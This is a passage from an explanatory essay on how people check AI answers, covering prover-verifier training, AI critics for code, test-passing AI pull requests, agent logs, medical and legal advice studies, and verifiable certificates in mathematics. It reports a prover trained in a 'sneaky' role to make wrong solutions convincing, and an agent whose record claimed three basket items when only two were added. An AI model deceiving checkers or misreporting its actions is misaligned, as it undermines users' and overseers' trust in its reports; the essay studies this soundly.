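2. A much larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that do so.
3. The researchers add the prover's solutions to the verifier's training material, so that old tricks stop working.

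The sneaky solutions to the problem about Shawna's father show how the mistakes changed. An early one has Shawna's age right, at 9, but gives 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplies 3 by 5 to get Shawna's age, which makes her father 75. The later solution's arithmetic is all correct, so a checker has to notice that it used the wrong number from the question.

In the main human test, 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgments. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as the cycles went on, and by the end they did as well as they had on the original model's solutions. The prover also improved at maths, but only about half as much as the model trained purely for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid it by letting one model solve the problem and training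 a second to rewrite the solution in a checkable form.

Wen and colleagues' models could exploit the same weak check throughout their training, while here the verifier improved whenever a wrong solution got past it. But it can improve only if someone knows which solutions are wrong, which is easy with school maths and may be impossible with answers beyond every expert. The contractors could also have solved these problems themselves with a little more time, so the experiment tested how quickly people could check an answer, not whether they could check one they could never have produced.

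The method also produces a model that is good at misleading people. In a pilot, ten contractors judged the sneaky solutions less accurately with each cycle. The researchers warn that practice or tiredness may have affected this result, because everyone saw the cycles in the same order.

### Giving reviewers an AI critic

A critic model can help people check answers from models that were not trained to make their answers checkable. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found many more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), using CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes.

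To get code with known mistakes, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python programs written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also ran an AI critic on the altered program and were supposed to keep only bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

Contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on those ratings. This is RLHF again, but the raters knew where at least one bug was, so a critique that sounded expert but missed that bug was less likely to impress them.

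The human reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took about 50 minutes per program, five times as long as Wen and colleagues' students had. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because people wrote shorter reviews. Some reviewers also didn't know the software libraries, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

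CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more false ones.

When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, their reviews covered the serious problems much better than reviews by people alone. These reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Reviewers often deleted comments but added them less often, so they mainly helped by filtering out the critic's mistakes. A non-programmer would find that difficult, since an invented bug can sound as plausible as a real one.

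CriticGPT also found problems that human raters had overlooked. The researchers ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. These percentages don't directly measure how much the critiques helped people, because CriticGPT also selected the answers most likely to be bad.

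The programs were short, single files. The inserted bugs were more serious and harder for people to spot than the mistakes models make naturally. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs that arise from several distant parts of a program, although such bugs are common in large projects.

### What passing the tests shows

Automatic tests are the usual way to check software without reading it. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, an AI agent has to change the code of an open-source project to fix a real problem. As Epoch AI explains, the benchmark then runs two sets of tests. One set failed on the old code, so passing it now indicates that the change fixed the problem. The other set passed before, so passing it again indicates that the change broke nothing else.

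In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of such projects to review 265 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, that had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have accepted between a third and a half of the AI-written changes, depending on which model had written them.

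The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

Some rejections were about untidy or unconventional code, which matters a lot to maintainers but may not matter to someone who needs a program once. In other cases the change broke something else or did not properly fix the problem, even though it had passed tests meant to catch both failures.

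The agents had only one attempt at each change, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after feedback. METR therefore does not conclude that the models could not produce acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a test written for one particular change may reject a different but equally valid solution. When maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, METR found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one of the 27 problems involved.

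A test checks a program's behaviour on one input. A proof checker can cover every possible input, but only if someone has written an exact specification of what the program should do.

### What someone sees by using a program

A person who cannot read code can still learn a lot by running it. They can see whether a booking form accepts a date, whether an invoice adds up and whether a saved file opens again. For a small tool with visible results, this may be enough. But people tend to try ordinary inputs, as the students did, and to check the feature they asked for. If a change breaks a different feature, they may not notice until they next use that feature. Untidy code may cause no trouble until someone has to modify it.

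Security holes can stay hidden even longer. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a user asks ChatGPT for a function that opens only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's full address starts with "/safedir". A user who tries a few files will find that those in the folder open and those elsewhere don't. But the address of a file in a folder called "/safedir-private" also starts with "/safedir", so the function would open that file too. CriticGPT identified this weakness and another involving symbolic links, which are shortcuts that can lead from inside the folder to a file outside it.

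More ordinary use would probably not have revealed the problem. If a flaw affects one in a million ordinary inputs, a thousand random ones have about a 0.1% chance of triggering it. But an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one that works.

Once someone has described the flaw, though, a non-programmer can confirm it by creating a folder with a similar name and trying to open a file in it. Non-programmers could filter a critic's other comments the same way, by asking for an input that makes the program misbehave and then trying it. An invented bug would usually fail this test. The test can't reveal bugs that the critic misses, and some real flaws are hard to demonstrate safely.

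### Reviewing an agent's steps

AI agents can carry out long tasks on a computer, and many keep a record of what they did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can use such records to find mistakes. They ran three studies at Microsoft with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

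In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent did not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

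Many participants found the records long and repetitive, and the records could also be wrong. In a pizza-ordering task, the agent's record listed three items added to the basket. The participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

For the second study, the researchers made shorter summaries by hand and asked people to judge finished answers. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between formats, which may explain some of the difference.

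People who accepted a wrong answer most often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because an agent can take the right steps on the right website and still copy the wrong price.

The third study compared the ordinary record with a new display that linked the checklist to the relevant steps and screenshots. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could browse the web. Half of the answers were wrong.

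| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

(The counts in the second and third rows follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.)

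The new display helped people catch errors faster, but they did not catch more errors. The false acceptance rate was 46% either way, and people were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted. The checklist may have contributed to this because it was based on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick for any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met.

The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. The participants had some experience with AI agents. Many checked answers by redoing the task themselves, though several doubted they would do this in everyday life. One participant could confirm individual facts but could not check whether the agent's search was complete.

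## Members of the public with a chatbot or a search engine

Someone with a worrying symptom usually has to describe it before they have an answer to check, and a chatbot's reply depends on what they mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people manage this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), later published in Nature Medicine. They gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK, who had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

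| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | no significant difference from people using a model |

The models clearly had knowledge that their users did not get. Judging by the conversation logs, some of it was lost because of what users told the models, and some after the models replied. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out relevant facts. The models still named a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations or more, but only about a third of users' final answers included one. So around half of the correct suggestions, often made alongside wrong ones, never reached those answers.

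Small differences in wording also affected the model's advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. The conflict between the replies would have been the clearest sign that something was wrong, but neither user could see the other's reply.

### Reading a finished answer

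Removing the conversation does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 600 people in Germany a description of a real patient's symptoms and asked whether the patient needed emergency care, a doctor or only self-care. Participants then saw a reply from ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and answered again. The researchers had entered the full description themselves, so participants could not leave out a key fact.

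Accuracy barely changed with ChatGPT (54.8% before and 54.2% after) but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada. The difference came mostly from patients who could safely look after themselves. People judged 13.1% of these cases correctly before using Ada and 36.9% after, while with ChatGPT the share fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. People who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's reply usually moved towards more urgent care.

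Ada's users improved, but Ada alone was right on 19 of the 27 cases (about 70%), so they probably still did worse than if they had always followed it. The paper's counts of how often people switched after right and wrong advice are inconsistent with its totals. It lists 170 people who were wrong at first and then got correct advice from Ada, but only about 141 Ada users were wrong at first.

ChatGPT may have had little to add. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of this kind of decision. Language models alone were right 57.8% to 76.0% of the time and laypeople alone 47.3% to 62.4%, so the ranges overlap.

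A wrong answer displayed above ordinary search results can do more damage. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) asked each of 261 people whether melatonin helps with jet lag, whether antioxidants help with female infertility, or whether traction helps with lower back pain. Melatonin does help, but the other two treatments do not, according to reviews of the evidence. One group saw only search results. A second also saw an AI summary that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. A third saw the wrong summary and had a chatbot that gave guidance on judging sources but would not answer the question.

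| What people had | Right answers | Opened at least one result | Confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 65.9% | 85.2% | 5.33 |
| Search results and a wrong summary | 43.2% | 64.2% | 5.27 |
| The same, with a coaching chatbot | 52.2% | 42.4% | 5.08 |

Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, so people who saw the wrong summary had little sense that they were doing worse. The coaching chatbot didn't reliably help. One participant told it, "If i knew that i wouldnt need you". People spent about three minutes talking to it, nearly always before searching, and then opened fewer pages.

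People also strongly preferred "yes". Across all three groups, 89.4% were right about melatonin, even though most of them had a summary in which it was described as ineffective. Only 41.7% were right about antioxidants and 32.6% about traction. Search results with only a "yes" answer were about twice as common as those with only a "no", but people clicked on them first about 30 times as often. Someone who believes that treatments generally work will be right about melatonin without evaluating any evidence.

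### Whether people can recognise bad advice

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured more directly whether people can tell good medical answers from bad ones. The researchers took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. In one of three experiments, 96 members of the public read a mixture of AI and doctors' answers without knowing who had written them. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'.

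Readers were 2.6 times as likely to reject a low-accuracy AI answer as a high-accuracy one, but they rejected very few of either. If they had judged all 150 AI answers this way and kept only those they thought valid, the share of high-accuracy answers would have risen from 56% to 58%.

One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". GPT-3's answer could easily seem more careful to someone who doesn't know the condition.

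Some of the "low accuracy" answers that the public supposedly failed to reject may have been acceptable. The physicians who rated them could also answer "maybe", so the label does not always mean that an answer was wrong. The physicians also knew that the answers came from an AI, and a follow-up found that physicians rated AI answers lower when they knew this. Participants could not search for anything, and they were judging answers to other people's problems.

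Legal advice presents a similar difficulty. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) collected advice from GPT-4o and from lawyers on 18 problems in UK traffic, planning and property law, and ran three experiments with 288 people. Those who didn't know the source were slightly more willing to act on the AI's advice. In the first experiment, they rated their willingness at 7.23 out of 9 for the AI and 6.74 for the lawyers, and the second found the same result with a smaller gap. When people knew the source, their willingness to act on the two kinds of advice did not differ significantly.

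In the third experiment, people could tell the AI's advice from the lawyers' better than chance, but recognising an AI's style is a different skill from recognising a legal mistake. The researchers did not score the advice for correctness, so it may have been reasonable to prefer the AI's version in some cases.

In one of the problems, a council has told a homeowner to build a plain timber fence instead of a coloured metal one. GPT-4o cites two planning laws and suggests complying. The lawyer says that, unless the house is listed or in a protected area, a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain rules, which limit its height but not its colour or material. A reader can confirm that the laws GPT-4o cites exist, just as participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment confirmed true details. But to find the possible mistake, the reader would need to know that a different rule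 might apply.

Even professionals can be misled by a source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions alone and then with a model's help. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it had no supporting citation and 77% of the time if it had one. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they switched 8% of the time without a supporting citation and 65% of the time with one. With a supporting citation, then, physicians accepted both right and wrong advice much more often and were much worse at telling them apart. The comparison was not randomised, so the questions with supporting citations may have differed in other ways.

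### Who checks in everyday life

These experiments asked people to judge answers, which many would not do unprompted. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a public survey, found that people already trust AI information on health and legal matters, and that regular users trust it most. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied how Reddit users handled legal advice from AI. A minority compared several models, and some asked other users to assess the advice before acting on it. Others acted on it because it sounded like a lawyer and reassured them.

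In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. Checking depended mostly on people's attitudes to chatbots. People disagreed with the chatbot more when they thought a question was hard for it, which helped them when it was wrong but hurt them when it was right.

Feedback can improve these judgments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people relied heavily on models from the first trial, but adjusted when they learned whether the advice had been right. Without feedback, models still changed people's minds in 89% of the final trials where people had started with low confidence. But people rarely get quick feedback on medical or legal advice. A symptom may clear up despite bad advice, and a legal mistake may take years to cause trouble.

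### Novices with several models and hours to work

Access to language models made a large difference when questions were harder and people had more time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered sets of difficult biology questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, each typically did one longer computing task.

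Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5. Four sets of questions also had scores from experts who used the internet but no AI, and the novices with model access outscored those experts on three.

The models often did better without the novices. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, assisted novices scored 42.2% and models alone 60.5%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices scored 27.8%, the best model alone 21.1% and the average model 10.7%. This is weak evidence that people improved the answers, because the novices attempted only 18 questions from the exam and their lead over the best model amounts to about one right answer. The researchers also stopped collecting answers early because a few participants had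 found exam questions posted online. On the other tests, the novices could use several models over a long session, while the models alone answered most questions from a single prompt.

Time limits ranged from an hour and a half per question to 13 hours for the longest task. On most sets, assisted novices' scores improved as they worked, while the scores of people with only the internet barely changed, so more time seems to have helped mainly when people had a model to keep questioning. But the researchers did not assign people to different time limits, so they could not measure how much of the gain came from time. The comparison with experts is also less impressive because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Model access did not help on the 13-hour task, where assisted novices scored 53.4% and the others 58.2%. This may be because everyone had received the most useful research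 paper at the start.

### Benefiting from an answer without verifying it

In their written notes, 83.1% of the assisted novices described some attempt to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Novices who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

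Accuracy could rise this much without any successful checking. Suppose a novice working alone gets 5% of questions right and a model gets 20% right. If the novice accepts the model's answers on a random four fifths of the questions and answers the rest alone, they will score 17%, more than three times their unaided score. Yet they are just as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. The real novices may have been better at spotting errors, but we can't tell from their overall accuracy.

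The medical and biology results are compatible. In Bean and colleagues' study, the control group already named a relevant condition nearly half the time, and people using a model had to give it the facts and pick the right suggestion out of the conversation. The biology novices had the full question in writing, several models and far more time. They scored only 5% without help, so even a poorly checked answer was likely to be an improvement.

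Someone who only wants the best available answer may not need to verify it, provided the model is usually right and they give it the necessary facts. But if they defer to the model, they have no protection when it is wrong.

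## Answers that can be confirmed in minutes

For some questions, even a novice can catch a wrong answer without deferring to anyone. Suppose a chatbot replies that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97. The novice can check this with one multiplication. Finding the two numbers takes longer, since the obvious method is to divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn, and the first that divides it exactly is 83, the 23rd prime.

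A certificate is extra information supplied with an answer that lets a simple procedure confirm it. If someone asks a chatbot whether 8,051 has any factors besides 1 and itself, a bare "yes" is as hard to check as the question is to answer. If the chatbot adds the certificate 83 × 97, the person can confirm the answer by multiplying, without trusting the chatbot or knowing how it found the factors.

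The difference in difficulty between finding a number's factors and checking them grows with the size of the number. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. The difficulty of the search also depends on the methods people know. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can write it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) without searching for factors.

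### Quick to check, slow to solve

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers all have certificates that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer that quickly without a certificate.

Every type of question in P is also in NP, because a computer can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. P ≠ NP would mean that some types of question are in NP but not in P, so their "yes" answers are quick to check but no method can answer every case quickly. Because P ≠ NP is a claim about how the work grows as questions get longer, proving it would not show that any particular question is hard. It would not even show that factoring is hard in general.

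The definition of NP also promises nothing about "no" answers.

### Showing that something does not exist

Suppose a driver has to visit 20 towns and return to the start, and a model proposes a route shorter than 100 km. Anyone with a table of distances can confirm this by adding up 20 numbers.

If the model's answer is instead that no route is shorter than 100 km, the user has no route to check. The towns allow about 61 million billion different routes, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need almost two years to try them all. Better methods can settle the question for 20 towns much faster, but nobody knows of a type of short, easily checked proof that would work for every "no" answer to such questions.

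Some individual cases are easy to confirm. If every town is at least 6 km from its nearest neighbour, any route with 20 legs must be at least 120 km long. Prime numbers are another exception. Cook notes that software can produce quickly verifiable certificates that a number has no factors besides 1 and itself.

A claim to have found the best solution is partly a claim that nothing better exists. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei describes how Google's AlphaEvolve system looked for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Given the positions of the 11, a short program can confirm that they fit inside an outer hexagon of the claimed size without overlapping, but this check doesn't show that a smaller one is impossible.

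### A certificate for the best plan

Linear programming is a kind of optimisation in which the goal and all the limits are simple sums. For these problems, a certificate can prove that no better solution exists.

Suppose a carpenter earns $40 for each table and $30 for each chair. Either takes an hour to make, and the carpenter has 12 hours. A table uses two planks and a chair uses one, and there are 16 planks. For *x* tables and *y* chairs, the limits are

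*x* + *y* ≤ 12

2*x* + *y* ≤ 16

and the aim is to make 40*x* + 30*y* as large as possible. A program recommends four tables and eight chairs, which use all the hours and planks and earn $400. To show that no other plan earns more, it also supplies the numbers 20 and 10. The carpenter multiplies the first limit by 20 and the second by 10, then adds them:

20(*x* + *y*) + 10(2*x* + *y*) ≤ 20 × 12 + 10 × 16

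40*x* + 30*y* ≤ 400

The left side is now the carpenter's earnings, so no plan can bring in more than $400, and the carpenter has confirmed this without examining any other plans.

The multipliers 20 and 10 are called the dual solution. They are also the value of a little more time, at $20 an hour, and a little more wood, at $10 a plank. Whenever a linear program has a best solution, there are multipliers that prove it is the best. As Cook points out, finding the solution might take a powerful computer even if a phone could verify it.

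This guarantee doesn't hold when the answer must be in whole numbers. With an extra half hour, the multipliers show only that the carpenter can't earn more than $410, which would take three and a half tables and nine chairs. The best plan without half-finished furniture still earns $400, but no multipliers for these two limits can prove that it is the best. Route problems have the same difficulty, because a route must either include a road or leave it out.

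### Search questions written backwards

OpenAI released BrowseComp in 2025 to test how well AI systems find obscure information on the web. Its 1,266 questions are hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify, as *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains. The question writers worked backwards from an obscure fact, such as the title of a little-known novel, and listed conditions that it met but that would be hard to search for. InfoQ (2025) reports that they aimed for "single, indisputable, short answers" and made sure that leading models of the time could not find them.

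A person trying to identify a novel from a list of conditions might have to look through hundreds of websites, but someone who already has a title can look up that book and check it against each condition.

According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, experienced question writers attempted 1,255 of the questions and found answers to 29.2% within two hours. Of those answers, 86.4% matched the official ones. The other 50 or so satisfied the people who found them. Some of those people had probably misread a condition or accepted a partial match, while others may have found a different answer that also fitted. The trial measured how well people find answers, so it doesn't show how well they would judge a model's answers.

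GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 scored close to zero on BrowseComp when the benchmark came out, even with web access. The top score listed in LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* is now 92.1%, which the Chinese company Moonshot reported in October 2026 for a model that could take up to 500 steps per question.

A checker would have to reject wrong answers at least 12 times as often as right ones to improve on a model that accurate by overriding it. That is difficult, but BrowseComp answers are well suited to checking. A right answer meets every condition, so a careful checker should rarely reject it, and one clear failure is enough to reject a wrong answer.

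### When another answer also fits

Meeting every condition doesn't prove that an answer is the intended one, because another answer may meet them too. The table shows how each condition reduces this risk for an invented question about a novel. It assumes that there are 200,000 other novels and that the conditions are independent.

| Condition added | Share of novels that meet it | Other novels expected to meet all conditions so far | Chance that a novel that fits is the intended one |
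|---|---|---|---|
| Published in the 1970s | 1 in 10 | 20,000 | 0.005% |
| Author trained as a doctor | 1 in 50 | 400 | 0.25% |
| Set on an island | 1 in 20 | 20 | 5% |
| Under 200 pages | 1 in 4 | 5 | 20% |
| Translated into Finnish | 1 in 20 | 0.25 | 88% |
| Main character is a doctor | 1 in 25 | 0.01 | 99.5% |

The last column assumes that a searcher is equally likely to find any novel that fits. If λ other novels fit on average, the chance that the searcher has found the intended one is (1 − *e*^−λ)/λ.

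Real conditions often overlap. Doctors who write novels probably like to write about doctors, so the last condition might rule out only half of the remaining candidates instead of 24 in 25. The final figure would then be 94%. A question writer who starts from the answer can easily miss this overlap, because they know that the novel they chose fits but haven't looked for others.

### A grid of 446,224 signs

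In mathematics, an exact definition can take the place of a list of clues. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows match in exactly half of the columns. Here is one with four rows:

```
+ + + +
+ - + -
+ + - -
+ - - +
```

The number of rows in a Hadamard matrix must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. Mathematicians conjecture that every multiple of 4 works, but for about twenty years nobody could find a matrix with 668 rows. On 12 August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and two collaborators announced one, along with matrices for the 11 other missing sizes below 2,000. They had used Anthropic's Claude. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) verified all twelve in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* and noted that the announcement did not explain how the team found them.

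Nobody needs that explanation to check the matrix. The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Confirm that the grid has 668 rows and 668 columns, with a plus or minus sign in every position.
2. Take two rows and count the columns in which their signs match. The count must be 334.
3. Repeat this for all 222,778 pairs of rows.

The check takes about 149 million comparisons, which a computer can do in seconds. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) describes doing it on a phone while waiting in a queue, using about 20 lines of code from OpenAI's coding assistant Codex.

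Finding the matrix was far harder. Egan and colleagues worked out that it consists of four sequences of 166 signs, arranged in a regular pattern with a border. Even someone who knew that pattern would face about 10²⁰⁰ possible combinations of signs.

The check confirms that the matrix exists, but not that it was new. For that, a layperson has to rely on people who know the literature, and those people can make mistakes. Cook (2026), in *Constructing Hadamard matrices*, writes that nobody yet knew of a matrix with 2,004 rows. But a rule in the same post gives a matrix with *p* + 1 rows whenever *p* is a prime that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Since 2,003 is such a prime, the rule gives a matrix with 2,004 rows. Egan and colleagues give 2,396 as the smallest size still missing.

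### A counterexample in three formulas

A month earlier, Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its general form. The conjecture is about polynomial rules that move points in space. The Jacobian determinant describes what a rule does close to each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule never folds or crushes the space around a point, as described in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. According to the conjecture, another polynomial rule can then always send every point back to where it started.

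Alpöge's counterexample, as printed by Pissolato (2026), in *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture*, moves the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new point with these coordinates:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no function can reverse it. Anyone comfortable with fractions can confirm that the two outputs match. For the second point, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

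The other half of the check is confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes calculus or algebra software. Even a spot check is strong evidence, because the determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18. If it were not always −2, and someone chose *x*, *y* and *z* at random from a million values each, the chance of getting −2 would be at most 18 in a million, a guarantee that testing a computer program on random inputs doesn't provide.

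In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification". But he explains that trying formulas at random would probably never have found it, because for polynomials of this degree, 1,329 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

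### What the person checking still needs

Even with answers like these, a layperson needs an exact specification, a tool they can trust and access to the evidence.

A correct calculation can confirm the wrong thing if the question isn't specified properly. For example, if a question asks for two factors of 8,051 without ruling out 1, then 1 × 8,051 passes the multiplication test. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős were so unclear that the curator of a website about them had to decide what each one should mean.

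Laypeople find it harder to tell whether a calculation is relevant when the problem is more advanced. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Sra, 2026) presents more than 15 counterexamples that GPT Pro found over a year. The deciding step in one is that 7,125 is greater than 5 × 1,281. A child could check that, but it takes a specialist to see that these are the numbers the original problem was about. Sra accepts a counterexample only if it leaves the original conditions unchanged. He mentions another AI disproof that reportedly failed because it used a type of object that the conjecture excluded.

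*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) gives AI reviewers similar instructions. They must check every condition and recalculate the deciding quantities from the original definitions, but they must not reject a counterexample just because the accompanying explanation has a flaw. A checker with a good specification can largely ignore the explanation, and so avoid being persuaded by its true details, as people were by those in GPT-4's answers about Lojban.

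The checking tool can also be wrong. A program that compared only neighbouring rows of a Hadamard matrix would accept some grids that it should reject. A simple test is to change one sign in the 668-row matrix and run the program again. The altered row matches every other row in 333 or 335 columns, so a program that still accepts the grid is faulty.

Asking a chatbot whether a result is true does not replace running the check. A couple of days after Alpöge's announcement, Cook (2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*) asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that no counterexample existed, but putting the two points into the formulas would have shown that one did.

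These checks fail if the evidence is missing. If Alpöge's team had announced a 668-row matrix but kept it private, outsiders could not have checked it. An answer to a BrowseComp question may depend on a web page that has since disappeared. The carpenter's certificate also depends on facts outside the calculation, because $400 is the carpenter's maximum earnings only if there really are 12 hours and 16 planks.

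## Proofs checked by machine

Few theorems have a certificate as short as the carpenter's two multipliers. Usually a theorem can be established only by a complete proof, which a layperson can't follow. A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic, and a layperson can run it without understanding the proof.

Lean is mathematicians' favourite proof checker, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013. Until recently, people had to translate proofs into a formal language by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

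### How Lean checks a step

Suppose a theorem states that if *a* ≤ *b*, *b* ≤ *c* and *c* ≤ *d*, then *a* ≤ *d*. The author writes this statement in Lean's language and then gives commands for proving it, such as "combine these two facts". Lean turns the commands into a full derivation, known as a proof term, and passes it to a small program called the kernel (*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes the process in more detail). The kernel then works through the derivation:

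1. The rule is that *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *z* together give *x* ≤ *z*.
2. Applied to *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c*, the rule gives *a* ≤ *c*.
3. Applied to *a* ≤ *c* and *c* ≤ *d*, it gives *a* ≤ *d*. This is the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the author had tried to apply the rule to *a* ≤ *b* and *c* ≤ *d*, the kernel would have rejected the step, because the rule requires the second inequality to start with the number that ends the first, and *b* is not *c*.

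The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of its purpose or who wrote it. An AI system can guess wildly while searching for a proof, because the kernel rejects any guesses that don't work. Authors can also build on Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems that people have written and reviewed.

### A theorem with the right name and the wrong content

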